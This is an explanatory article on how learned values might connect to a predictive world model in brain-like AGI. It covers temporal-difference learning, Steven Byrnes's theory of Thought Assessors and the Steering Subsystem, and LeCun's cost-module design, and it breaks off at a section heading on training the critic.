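# Brain-like AGI architectures: how learned values might connect to a predictive world model

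## World models, values and plan stubs: the background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could reason and act across as wide a range of problems as people can. Brain-like AGI would run on principles of learning and cognition similar to those of the human brain. Researchers who expect such systems tend to agree roughly on how the systems would choose what to do. One learned part would predict what a plan would lead to, and something else would judge the prediction. No one has publicly shown a complete system of this kind, so claims about it are hypotheses, and the evidence for them comes from animals and simpler machines.

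### One decision

A person at her desk thinks "go to the café". The thought has almost no detail, but within a moment she foresees the walk in the rain, the queue, the warm cup and perhaps a meeting with a colleague who is angry with her. She feels drawn to the idea or put off by it. If it puts her off, she drops it and thinks of something else.

The rain and the queue came from her world model. A world model is the learned part of an agent that predicts what the agent will observe, including what it would observe if it took a given action. It also uses latent variables, which are internal quantities that stand for things the agent doesn't observe directly. For example, she cannot see her colleague's anger, but she infers it from a curt email and then predicts a cold greeting.

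A plan stub is an unfinished plan, such as "go to the café", whose consequences the world model fills in. "Plan stub" is a description, not an established technical term. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has the most detailed theory in this area, includes such plans in what he calls "thoughts".

We need two more terms to describe the feeling of being drawn or put off. A reward function is a fixed rule that scores the present moment. In animals it is innate, and in machines programmers write it. A reward for survival alone would arrive too late to teach an animal anything, as the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone points out in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Evolution instead supplied intermediate rewards for food and warmth, and also for play and exploration. But the woman at her desk is not tasting any coffee yet, so the reward function cannot score it. The pull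 she feels comes from a value function, which past rewards have trained to estimate how good a situation or plan will turn out to be.

People learn concepts such as "café" and "angry colleague" during their lives, and these concepts come to motivate them even though no gene encodes them. A value module is any learned circuit that reads the world model's latent variables and outputs a judgement that affects which plan the agent keeps. The main puzzle in this subject is how such a circuit comes to attach the right judgement to a concept that nobody planned for.

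### What counts as a world model

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces the idea of world models to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. He suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and choose the best. Early AI programs used handmade models. SHRDLU, in the late 1960s, could answer whether a pyramid can support a block because its programmers had given it a miniature world of blocks. Handmade models worked poorly in messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they can learn an approximation of their surroundings through training.

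Researchers still disagree about what a world model must contain, how much of it is innate and how to tell whether a network has one. An example in the same article shows why the last question is hard. Researchers from Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give directions between points in Manhattan, and it did so almost perfectly. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. The network had apparently learned a patchwork of local rules rather than a consistent street map. A person who finds the usual road to the café closed can find another way, because her model covers routes she has never walked. The designs discussed here also need a model that gives sensible predictions for actions the agent has not tried. Accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence that a system has such a model.

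### How reward becomes value

Reinforcement learning is learning what to do from reward: the agent acts, receives a reward, and changes so that actions with good results become more likely. The difficulty is delay. The coffee tastes good at the counter, but the decision that led to it happened ten minutes earlier. Temporal-difference learning is a standard way to train a value function across such gaps. Each estimate learns from the estimate that follows it, and at every step the learner computes an error, delta:

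δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the estimated value of the present situation, and V(next) is the estimated value of the next one. Gamma (γ), a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The learner then multiplies δ by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to V(now). A positive δ means things are going better than the old estimate implied.

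Suppose situation A (outside the café) always leads to situation B (at the counter), B gives a reward of 1, and the episode ends there. Let γ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5, with both values starting at 0. On the first pass, A gives no reward and B is still valued at 0, so δ at A is 0 and V(A) stays at 0. At B, δ is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(B) rises to 0.5. On the second pass, B is valued at 0.5, so δ at A is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and V(A) rises to 0.225. At B, δ is now 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(B) rises to 0.75.

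| Pass | δ at A | V(A) afterwards | δ at B | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 0.938 |

Value spreads backwards from the reward to the situation that came before it. After many passes, V(B) approaches 1, V(A) approaches 0.9 and the errors approach zero. If the coffee machine then breaks down, δ at B is 0 − 1 = −1, which signals that the expected reward did not arrive. The learner acquires these values by experiencing the transition from A to B, without needing a rule that A leads to B.

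Neuroscientists care about this formula because, as Marblestone's essay recounts, the responses of some dopamine neurons in animals closely parallel reward-prediction errors, of which δ is one. Other dopamine neurons may carry different signals.

### Proposing, judging and planning

A value estimate does not choose an action by itself, so many reinforcement learning systems divide the work between an actor, which picks what to do, and a critic, which estimates value and computes δ. δ corrects the critic's estimate and, when it is positive, also makes the actor more likely to repeat what it just did. After the learner's second pass, V(A) is 0.225. If the desk still has a value of 0, getting up and walking to A yields δ = 0.9 × 0.225 ≈ 0.2. The actor therefore becomes more inclined to get up, even though the pavement outside the café gives no reward. Byrnes's theory has a similar split, in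 which a part he calls the Thought Generator proposes thoughts and other circuits assess them.

An agent that acts only on stored values or habits is model-free. The Atari-playing program that DeepMind, an AI company, presented in 2013 worked this way. It learned a function, Q, that estimates the best total of future reward the agent can get after taking a given action in a given state. Model-free choice takes little computation, but stored values become outdated when the world changes. Suppose V(A) has settled at 0.9 and V(B) at 1, and the café then stops serving coffee. On the next visit, δ at A is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so V(A) does not change. V(B) halves when the learner reaches the counter and gets nothing. V(A) falls only on the visit after that, and only to 0.675.

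A model-based agent can avoid the wasted trips. In model-based reinforcement learning, as *Planning with Expectation Models* (2019) defines it, the agent has a model that approximates the environment's dynamics, or how one situation leads to another. If the agent knows that A leads to B and has heard that B has no coffee, it can work out that the trip is pointless before leaving the desk.

The usual recipe, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, describes, is to predict the results of several candidate action sequences and rank them. The score of each candidate adds up the rewards the model predicts over the next H steps and then adds an estimate of value for whatever comes later:

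score = r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H·V(situation after H steps)

With invented numbers, two steps of lookahead and γ at 0.9, going to the café might score −0.1 for the wet walk, 0.9 × 1 for the coffee and 0.81 × 0.2 for the rest of the afternoon, about 0.96 in total. Staying put at a mildly pleasant 0.3 per step, with the same afternoon to follow, scores about 0.73, so she goes to the café. The 0.2 comes from the value function, which estimates the value of everything after the two steps the model predicts.

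*Physical AI* also names a weakness of this recipe. A search over many candidates can exploit the model's mistakes, because it favours actions whose returns the system has overestimated. If the model is right about forty-nine cafés and wrongly predicts free cake at the fiftieth, the search will pick the fiftieth. Searching more candidates makes this worse, because the search is more likely to include an action whose return is overestimated.

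The form of the prediction also limits which value functions work with it. An expectation model, the subject of the 2019 paper, predicts only the average of the possible next situations. Suppose a café is equally likely to hold no friends or two, and a person enjoys the company of exactly one. The average is one friend, which looks ideal but never happens. *Planning with Expectation Models* deals with this by restricting the value function to be linear, a weighted sum of features of the situation. For a linear function, the value of the average equals the average of the values, so averaging the situations doesn't distort their expected value. But a weighted sum over "number of friends" cannot express a preference for exactly one. The designs of the world model and the value module therefore constrain each other, even when an engineer treats them as separate components.

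Byrnes uses "model-based reinforcement learning" more loosely than most textbooks do, to cover any agent that predicts, learns from reward and uses its predictions to plan. People clearly do all three. Whether their brains use anything like the algorithms above is a separate and much harder question.

### The brain parts that matter here

Only a few pieces of anatomy are necessary to follow the argument.

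- Cortex: the folded outer sheet of the brain, which in Byrnes's hypothesis holds most of the learned world model.
- Striatum: a structure beneath the cortex that appears to learn by some form of temporal-difference learning, according to Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*.
- Hypothalamus: a small region at the base of the brain with innate circuits for drives such as hunger, mating and seeking company.
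- Brainstem: the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, home to many reflexes and to a mostly innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats.
- Dopamine neurons: cells that release the chemical dopamine, many of them in the midbrain at the top of the brainstem, some of which respond much as δ would.

### From many cost functions to brain-like AGI

In 2016, Marblestone and colleagues hypothesised that the brain optimises cost functions, which in machine learning are measures of error that training reduces. They also hypothesised that these functions differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops, and that the optimisation happens inside an architecture that evolution has already structured for it.

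The case for many cost functions rests on what a young animal has to learn. If a general-purpose learner only looks for patterns in its input, nothing directs it to the things that matter to its species, or to learning them in a useful order. Evolution could have built in the finished skill, but specifying a cost function that leads quickly to the skill may take far fewer biological resources. The paper's example is face recognition. An infant's brain might start with a crude innate detector for two dots above a line and use it to train a proper face-recognising area, which social signals could then train further to read expressions. Song learning in birds has been studied more closely. A young bird memorises a tutor's song, and researchers believe that it learns to sing by comparing its own notes with that memory. In fruit flies, some twenty types of dopamine neuron connect to separate compartments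 of the mushroom body, a learning centre, where they train distinct odour classifiers. So at least one animal has many teaching signals, whereas a simple textbook agent has one, though this does not establish that the mammalian cortex works the same way as the fly's brain.

Marblestone and colleagues distinguish cost functions from value functions. A cost function trains a particular circuit, which may have nothing to do with reward, while a value function predicts the animal's total future reward. They consider value functions important but only part of how the brain learns, because in their view reward does not train the whole brain end to end.

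They also suggest why evolution might have kept the learning algorithm separate from the cost functions it optimises. If the whole cortex shares one general-purpose algorithm, any improvement to it helps every area, while a change to one area's cost function can improve that area without affecting the others. This is an argument about what would have been convenient, and they present it as a hypothesis. They leave open when such a division arose and how the brain implements it, and call existing theories of how the brain optimises anything "still preliminary".

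Byrnes's version is more definite about where things are in the brain. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, first published in 2022 and revised in 2026, divides the brain in two. According to the third post, *Two subsystems*, more than 90% of the brain learns from scratch, meaning it starts life with no useful content. This part includes the cortex, the striatum and several other regions. The rest, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a largely innate set of circuits that contains the reward function. Byrnes goes further than the 2016 paper by concluding from this that all human desires, including compassion and the love of justice, come directly or indirectly from that innate reward function.

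Marblestone himself connects the two proposals in his Asterisk essay. He had been asking since 2016 which training signals the brain uses, and he presents Byrnes's theory as new insight into that question. He likes the theory but describes it as "far from validated in its details".

The series asks how to safely use a "brain-like" AGI, meaning one built on "similar principles of learning and cognition as the human brain". Such an AGI need not copy the brain neuron by neuron, and its hardware and synaptic chemistry could be completely different. Engineers could take the principles from neuroscience or reinvent them without studying the brain.

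Researchers disagree about whether AI will develop this way. Byrnes expects that large language models will not reach general intelligence and that researchers will converge on something closer to the brain's design. His view overlaps with that of Yann LeCun, who has proposed his own modular architecture. Many other researchers think that sufficiently large language models can do without a separately built world model. Marblestone concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's account has little relevance to AI safety.

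A brain-like AGI could learn and plan much as people do but have entirely different motives, because its programmers, not human evolution, would write its reward function. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes describes the reward function as a slot in the source code that the programmers can fill with whatever they like.

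## Theory: Byrnes's account of how the brain judges a thought

Byrnes's theory is mainly meant to explain how a fixed, fairly simple innate rule comes to govern what a person does about cafés, debts and old friends, although no gene can refer to any of them.

This account is a hypothesis about animals, especially people. Byrnes presents it as his current view, not as the consensus among neuroscientists, and he has revised its anatomy several times since 2022. He expects it to apply largely unchanged to other mammals and more loosely to other vertebrates.

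### The loop from thought to valence

In Byrnes's account, the Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, holds the world model and produces thoughts. The Thought Assessors, a large set of small learned circuits, take these thoughts as input and make forecasts. The Steering Subsystem, the mostly innate hypothalamus and brainstem, uses the forecasts to judge each thought.

Byrnes uses "thought" to mean whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, which includes a plan, a memory, a tune in the head and the sight of the desk. The world model limits which thoughts are possible. The woman at her desk can imagine a cat sitting on her keyboard, but she can't think she is actually looking at one, because what she sees contradicts it. She also can't picture a static spinning octagon, because "static" and "spinning" are incompatible. If she itches badly enough, she will find it hard to think about anything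 else. Many thoughts remain possible, and past valence influences which one comes up, in this case "go to the café".

The Thought Assessors then take the thought as input. Byrnes supposes that there are hundreds or even thousands of them, and that each forecasts one signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as a sweet taste, pain in the arm, goosebumps, crying or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. They can use anything active in the Thought Generator, including latent variables, so the thought "I'm about to eat some candy" is enough for a forecast of sweetness, even with no candy in sight. Byrnes calls the full set of forecasts the scorecard, and one of its entries is a forecast of valence.

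The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and runs an innate calculation. Some of the results are bodily, such as hormones and reflexes. Another is valence, a single signal for how good the current thought is overall. If valence is strongly positive, the thought grows stronger, brings up follow-up thoughts and can start to move muscles. If valence is strongly negative, the thought vanishes and the Thought Generator produces another, which Byrnes compares to re-rolling dice.

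The Steering Subsystem then sends each Thought Assessor a signal showing what its forecast should have been, and the Assessor adjusts. The Thought Generator's world model learns from errors in predicting the senses, and the Generator also shifts towards choosing thoughts that receive positive valence. In the brain, all of this would happen continuously and in parallel, and the order here is only for explanation.

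In reinforcement learning terms, the Thought Generator combines the actor with the world model, and the Thought Assessor that forecasts valence is the critic. A simple textbook agent has no counterpart to the other Thought Assessors. They count as value modules whenever their forecasts affect which plan the person keeps.

### Why the brain would need a scorecard

Byrnes introduces the scorecard to solve an interface problem. A cortex that learns from scratch has no fixed place for any concept, so innate wiring can't connect to the neurons that will later represent it.

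His example is a mouse that sees a dark shape expanding overhead. The mouse should run the first time this happens, because the shape is often a bird of prey. Its visual cortex may well learn to represent such shapes, but which neurons do so depends on the mouse's experience, so no genetic instruction could connect them to the running circuit in advance. Byrnes concludes that innate reactions need a sensory system that doesn't learn. He thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden has described this duplication as clumsy design, but Byrnes says he would build it into an AGI.

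A hardwired detector can pick out a looming shape, but not debt, popularity or soy sauce. For concepts like these, Byrnes proposes that the genes supply a channel with a fixed meaning, such as crying, and a teaching signal that indicates when crying happens. The brain then learns which activity in the cortex predicts crying. For example, the latent variables behind the thought of kittens shivering in cold rain belong to the world model, where they help a person recognise such a scene and reason about it. The Thought Assessor for crying has also learned that these variables tend to be active before tears, so a person can bring on tears by imagining the kittens.

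People can wiggle a thumb at will, but they can cry or salivate only indirectly, by choosing what to think about. Byrnes takes this as a hint that crying and salivating have their own teaching signals from the brainstem, which a person's wishes don't affect.

In Byrnes's account, the channel for goosebumps means the same thing in everyone, but the thoughts that activate it differ from person to person. The Steering Subsystem receives far less detail than the cortex has, because a thought about a café, a wet street and an angry colleague reaches it only as a list of numbers.

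### Predicting a moment ahead, and then much further

Byrnes builds the Thought Assessors from a simple component that he calls a short-term predictor. For example, if a golfer often hears a shout of "Fore!" half a second before a ball hits her in the face, she will soon flinch at the shout. The circuit behind the flinch produces an output from context signals, which are any signals that might be informative. It also receives a supervisor signal, which indicates what the output should have been. To produce the output 0.3 seconds early, the circuit can track which context signals tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor and strengthen their connections to the output. Irrelevant context signals do no harm because their connections aren't strengthened.

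An innate flinch works the first time, but a learned one can respond to cues that no ancestor met, such as the low ceiling of a particular room, and to latent variables such as "I am playing golf". The brain also learns it faster than it could by trial and error, because the supervisor specifies the correct output, whereas a reward only indicates how well things went and leaves the learner to find out what to change.

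Predicting a fraction of a second ahead is enough for flinching but not for deciding to walk to the café. For longer forecasts, Byrnes proposes a closed loop in which the predictor's own output is, most of the time, also its training signal. In his first example, digestion, the output is a proposed amount of digestive enzyme for the body to make. In defer-to-predictor mode, the Steering Subsystem uses that amount and also returns it to the predictor as the correct answer. In override mode, the Steering Subsystem has evidence of its own, so it sets a different amount and returns that as the correct answer instead. It increases production if there is food in the mouth and too little enzyme, and it stops production if enzyme has been made for a long time and no food has arrived.

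Write V for the predictor's output, which depends on the current context, and R for the value that an override imposes. The error that drives learning is then:

while deferring: error = V(0.3 seconds later) − V(now)

at an override: error = R − V(now)

While the loop defers, any change in the output counts as an error in the earlier output, so learning pushes the output to stay level. At an override, learning pushes the output from just beforehand toward R. To satisfy both conditions, the predictor has to output the value of the next override as soon as the context gives any clue to it, even an hour ahead. If the next override depends partly on chance, the predictor settles on the average value. This makes it a long-term predictor, although each comparison spans only 0.3 seconds.

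Byrnes illustrates the loop with a story from the psychotherapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder and wait. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, and then the fear suddenly disappeared for good. On Byrnes's reading, the boy's situation hardly changed, so his fear predictors kept producing the same output and the Steering Subsystem kept adopting it. Eventually an innate circuit overrode them, because a body can't stay alarmed forever while nothing happens. The override produced an error that changed the predictors. The anecdote fits the theory, but other theories of fear could probably explain it too.

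#### How this differs from temporal-difference learning

While the circuit defers, its error is the temporal-difference error δ with the reward r set to 0 and the discount γ set to 1. At an override, temporal-difference learning would add the reward to the estimate of what comes next, but Byrnes's circuit replaces that estimate with R. His predictor therefore estimates only the value at the next override, whereas a textbook value function estimates the discounted sum of all future rewards. Suppose an outing brings a coffee worth 1 and, an hour later, a pastry worth 1. With no discounting, the textbook value before the outing is 2, and Byrnes's predictor outputs 1.

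Byrnes prefers the replacing version because people don't seem to add up their experiences. A stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. He suspects that neither version is exactly right, and he doesn't think the choice matters much for the overall theory. He argues that people can still turn down a treat that would bring disaster tomorrow, because they explicitly think about tomorrow and find the thought unpleasant.

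Temporal-difference learning also has a reputation for being slow over long gaps, because value moves back only one step per attempt. At 0.3 seconds a step, a person would need roughly ten million holidays before she could plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that some of the context lasts. When someone goes out for coffee, the latent variable "I'm getting coffee" is active at the desk, in the rain and at the counter. Suppose the predictor's output is a weight multiplied by that variable, with the weight starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. The first sip imposes an R of 1, and the weight rises to 0.5. On the next trip, the output is already 0.5 as she leaves the desk. Learning can be this fast only because the world model already has a concept that spans the whole errand.

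Byrnes also departs from textbook temporal-difference learning by proposing that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero when a thought is interrupted. For example, a student may be wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation when her phone alarm reminds her of an appointment. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would use the change in her mood to update the value of taking the square root. Pausing learning would prevent this, and would also let people put a half-finished plan aside and return to it later without the interruption changing how they value it.

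#### Could the loop oscillate?

While the loop defers to the predictor, it checks the predictor's earlier output against its later output, so any output that repeats at the interval between them has no error. A reader of Byrnes's series pointed out that both a constant output and a wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds meet this condition. Such a loop could start to oscillate, much as a microphone squeals when it picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The reader wondered whether epileptic seizures are this kind of failure.

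Byrnes conceded that the wave would have zero error but doubted that it would ever start. The predictor's output depends only on the context and the predictor's connection strengths, so it cannot vary while both stay constant. He thinks the connections change little in 0.3 seconds. He added that goosebumps don't flicker on and off several times a second.

The reader answered that a real neuron can fire rhythmically on constant input, and that a slow learner will learn almost nothing from overrides if they take up only a second a week. Byrnes replied that an override can last longer than a second, since Burns probably stood calmly on his ladder for several seconds before climbing down, and that the brain can replay a memory many times afterwards. He also said that epilepsy has many causes and can begin in areas where he doesn't expect to find these predictors.

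His reply works for a predictor whose output depends only on the present context, but it is less convincing for one with internal rhythms, which biological circuits often have. Byrnes says he has run the algorithm only in his head, so a simulation could still show that the loop needs an extra mechanism to keep it stable.

### When innate circuits overrule the guess

Valence has a long-term predictor of its own. Byrnes's example is a man going upstairs to fetch a sweater. For the thirty seconds on the stairs he is still cold, and nothing good has happened that his brainstem could detect. But the relevant Thought Assessor has learned that "I'm getting my sweater" leads to something pleasant, so it outputs a positive guess. Without evidence to the contrary, the Steering Subsystem uses that guess as the actual valence, so he keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, the warmth and soft wool trigger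 the Steering Subsystem to override the guess.

The Steering Subsystem can also overrule the guess because of its own sensory input, such as pain or the sight of a snake. Or it can act on another entry in the scorecard, as Byrnes thinks happened in an experiment with salt-deprived rats. He doubts that the brain really switches between two distinct modes, and thinks it more likely takes a weighted average of the learned guess and the innate calculation.

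Valence therefore behaves like a reward at some moments and like a value estimate at others. It is also less tied to outside events than textbook reward, which depends only on the state of the world and the agent's action. For example, a person lying alone in bed can think of something funny and laugh, and on Byrnes's theory the laughter triggers a positive override even though nothing around them has changed.

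### Comparing the café with the gym

Take just three entries in the scorecard, and suppose that the woman's bodily state stays fixed, so that the innate calculation reduces to a weighted sum. With invented weights:

valence = 1.0 × sweet + 0.8 × company − 2.0 × pain

| Thought | Sweet | Company | Pain | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the café | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Go to the gym | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

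The café gets 0.6 for sweetness and 0.24 for company. The gym gets 0.32 for company and loses 0.2 for pain. In a real brain the calculation would be messier, and the weights would shift with hunger, illness and many other things.

According to Byrnes, a woman choosing between the café and the gym never considers both at once. She thinks of the café, then of the gym, which has lower valence. The drop in valence weakens the thought of the gym until the thought of the café returns. Byrnes believes this because he thinks a whole thought is a pattern of activity across practically the entire cortex. "Go to the café" and "go to the gym" are different patterns in the same pools of neurons, so the cortex can't hold both at once without mixing them up. He compares it to a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several memories as stable patterns but can settle into only one at a time.

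Suppose the cortex were halfway between the two patterns and the Thought Assessors averaged their forecasts. The scorecard would read 0.3, 0.35 and 0.05, for a valence of 0.48, which describes neither plan. Valence is also a single signal about the whole thought, so it could not indicate which half to drop.

The gym's valence is still positive, so a rule that dropped only negative thoughts would keep it. The fall from 0.84 must therefore matter too. Byrnes treats this comparison with the earlier thought as implicit, and his guess about its evolution suggests how it might work. Some bacteria swim in a straight line and occasionally tumble into a random new direction. They tumble less often when conditions are improving and more often when conditions are getting worse, which on average carries them somewhere better. A bacterium only needs to detect whether conditions are getting better or worse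 to do this, without comparing a list of options. Byrnes thinks brains could have added better options and better forecasts to a mechanism of this kind.

Byrnes thinks that all vertebrates compare thoughts this way. He imagines a fish swimming to its cave when it comes to a gap in the kelp that leads to the reef, where it often feeds. For perhaps a quarter of a second, its thought is "I'm swimming right, to the reef". If that thought has a higher valence than the thought of swimming to the cave, the fish turns. If not, the old thought returns and the fish swims on, perhaps with a slight twitch to the right. For the human case, Byrnes relies mainly on introspection, though he also cites recordings of rats at a fork in a maze.

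Byrnes accepts that brains also compare some options side by side. In the lamprey, an eel-like fish, separate loops for tracking prey, fleeing and holding on to a rock compete for control of the muscles, and he thinks something similar happens while each thought is forming. When a reader asked why these half-formed candidates don't have to take turns too, Byrnes replied that weak activity can stay within a tiny part of the cortex. It has to outcompete the existing pattern before it can spread and become the new thought, which takes about a tenth of a second.

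### From the taste of a cake to a plan

In the comparison, "café" already had good scores. Byrnes uses the example of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, to explain where such scores come from. He supposes that he tried a slice two years ago and has wanted another ever since.

Before the first bite, his world model already contains the concept "me eating prinsesstårta", which it learned through prediction, as it learned "grass" and "standing up". He might even say and believe that the cake will be delicious, but his Thought Assessors forecast only mild pleasure, and he can't adjust them at will. When he bites, the taste signal splits, with one branch going to the cortex and the other to the medulla, in the brainstem, where innate circuits trigger saliva, hormones and strongly positive valence. The forecasts were too low, so the Steering Subsystem sends corrections.

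The corrections change how the Thought Assessors respond to whatever thought is active, a step Byrnes calls credit assignment. The active thought here is "me eating prinsesstårta", so that concept now produces a forecast of positive valence whenever it comes up. An innate response to certain chemicals on the tongue has become a learned response to an idea, so he can want the cake even when he can't see one. The procedure is crude, and a man who wins a prize may come to value either hard work or the underwear he wore that day.

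Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of how wanting the cake leads to a plan for getting it. His sketch starts from a series of thoughts that all involve eating the cake but are increasingly "real": idle musing, a hypothetical plan, a decision, and a fork on its way to the mouth. Early in life, the Thought Assessors learn that the most real thoughts often come just before the reward, and that less real ones often come just before more real ones. Value spreads back along the series, much as it spread from the counter to the pavement. Once the cake is good, the idle thought of eating it is slightly good, a workable plan is better, and a decision is better still. A thought that moves closer to action raises valence and tends to stay, while one that moves away lowers valence and tends to vanish. The person who wants the cake therefore eventually acts, for example by phoning the bakery or dropping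 hints before his birthday.

One reader thought that this would favour daydreaming. Vividly imagining the cake surely activates the concept more strongly than searching a map for a cash machine to get money for the ingredients, yet the search is more likely to end in cake. Byrnes answered that people can tell a fantasy from a viable plan, so the cortex must contain signals that differ between the two, and the Thought Assessors can learn to use them. Fantasies keep some appeal because they sometimes lead to plans. He then revised the post to avoid taking a position on what makes a thought "real". His reply removes the contradiction, but it makes the explanation of planning depend on a signal he doesn't specify.

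Other entries in the scorecard can get in the way of a plan. Suppose he feels sick when he wants to order a cake for next week. The thought of ordering carries a weak forecast of eating, which lowers the thought's valence while he is nauseous. He knows he will feel fine next week, but the phone call is still faintly disgusting. He may order anyway because the learned valence guess is strong enough, or because he thinks of himself as someone who plans sensibly, which is a different thought with a different scorecard. Byrnes believes that forecasts of saliva, sweetness and the like matter mostly in the last seconds before an event, but that in people, and probably in other primates, they also have some influence on longer plans.

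Byrnes uses cake as his example because the innate circuits behind the wish for it are fairly easy to identify. He admits that nobody knows which circuits lie behind his occasional wish to do a silly dance in front of a mirror. He explains ideals the same way he explains the wish for cake. When a hunger striker wants both food and freedom, Byrnes sees a conflict between two innate drives, with the one behind the wish for freedom working through far more elaborate thoughts.

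Byrnes traces all motives to innate drives. His main argument is that every series of "but why do you care about that?" questions has to end in something that simply feels good or bad, and that prediction alone can't supply the feeling. He also points to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. If its reward were always zero, he says, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. This is good evidence that an algorithm like MuZero needs a reward to acquire goals, but weaker evidence about people, because applying it to them requires assuming that human motivation works the same way.

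### The four separation assumptions

Byrnes's account depends on four claims about which parts of the brain are separate, which we call the separation assumptions. If any of them is false, the theory needs revision.

**Prediction is learned apart from value.** In his 2021 essay *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines a redesigned brain in which a bad experience adjusts every connection to make that experience less likely in future. Ned, who has this brain, goes camping, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The update makes camping less appealing to him, as intended. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. His beliefs will stay accurate only if something other than reward trains them, and the natural candidate is the difference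 between what he predicted and what he then sensed.

The separation is only partial in Byrnes's account, since both prediction and valence train the Thought Generator. It learns what is possible from sensory prediction, and which of the possible thoughts to have from valence. Motives also affect the world model indirectly, because people seek out information about things that interest them. But the theory requires that valence not directly alter what the world model predicts.

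**Innate rules are protected from learning.** *Reward Is Not Enough* describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as "more-or-less locked down" because they calculate the reward. If the reward also trained the circuits that calculate it, they could do perfectly by always outputting the maximum, whatever happened to the animal, and the animal would have no reason to eat. The Thought Assessors are less strongly protected. Each learns from its own teaching signal instead of the main reward, so a person can't make herself look forward to the dentist just because looking forward to it would be pleasant.

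Byrnes allows that the innate circuits change in some ways. He thinks the hypothalamus probably has many specific rewiring rules, such as one that makes an animal eat extra salt after repeated shortages. He distinguishes these rules from a general learning algorithm because the genome specifies what will change and when. The circuits are also not protected from deliberate action. "I'm going to have surgery to alter my Steering Subsystem" is a thought like any other, and Byrnes sees no reason why its valence couldn't be high.

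**Proposing and judging thoughts are separate jobs.** The Thought Generator produces a thought, and the Thought Assessors and Steering Subsystem evaluate it. But past valence has trained the Thought Generator, so its proposals already reflect earlier judgements, and half-formed options compete before there is a complete thought to judge. Byrnes prefers to think of the learning and steering parts of the brain as two gears in one machine, and he warns against picturing them as rival agents. The learning part can't sustain a thought unless the steering part evaluates it favourably, and the steering part doesn't understand the world or make plans.

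**Innate circuits receive information about thoughts only through a fixed set of scores.** Any two thoughts with the same scores must therefore get the same valence in a given bodily state. For example, if the Thought Assessors had never learned to distinguish a friend from someone pretending to be one, the thought of lunch with either person would get a valence of 0.84.

One of those scores is the learned guess at valence, which the Steering Subsystem mostly adopts during long plans. A reader asked Byrnes whether, at such times, the learned circuits supply all the information that determines which thought survives. He answered that, within the limits of his model, they basically do. The innate rule therefore controls a long plan mainly through how it trained the Thought Assessors earlier.

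## Theory: other ways to attach values to a world model

Byrnes puts learned forecasters between the world model and a set of innate circuits. Other researchers also start with a learned world model and a mechanism that favors some outcomes over others, but they differ on which part reads the world model, what is innate, whether there is one score or many, and how the agent settles on a plan.

All of these accounts are hypotheses. LeCun's is a design for machines, Millidge's account and active inference are mainly about brains, and the supporters of shard theory apply it to both.

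### LeCun: a fixed cost and a trainable critic

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with six modules. Perception estimates the present state of the world, and the world model predicts which states would follow from a sequence of actions. An actor proposes the actions, a cost module scores the predicted states, and a short-term memory stores states with their costs. The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the other five for the current task.

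In this design, the cost module reads the world model. Its output is a single number that LeCun calls energy. It measures the agent's "discomfort", so lower is better. For a predicted state s:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + u₂·IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁·TC₁(s) + v₂·TC₂(s) + …

The intrinsic cost (IC) measures how bad the current state is. Each of its terms is a hard-wired drive. In a robot, one term might rise when the battery runs low, and another might fall when people nearby look happy. The trainable critic (TC) estimates future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the weights u and v, which determine how much each term currently counts, and the weighted terms are added into a single score.

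To plan, the actor proposes actions a[0], a[1] and so on, and the world model predicts each state from the one before it, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The actor then looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost over T steps:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The agent carries out the first action in its plan, observes the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades.

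Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. The agent chains these calculations backwards from F, through the world model, to the actions, and so finds out how to improve its plan. If walking a little faster would mean less time in the rain, the calculation shows that F falls as speed rises, and the actor increases the speed. In Byrnes's account, by contrast, valence indicates how good a thought is but not how to change it. Calculating improvements this way suits actions that vary smoothly. For a discrete choice, like café or gym, the actor would need another method, such as searching a tree of options.

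#### Training the critic

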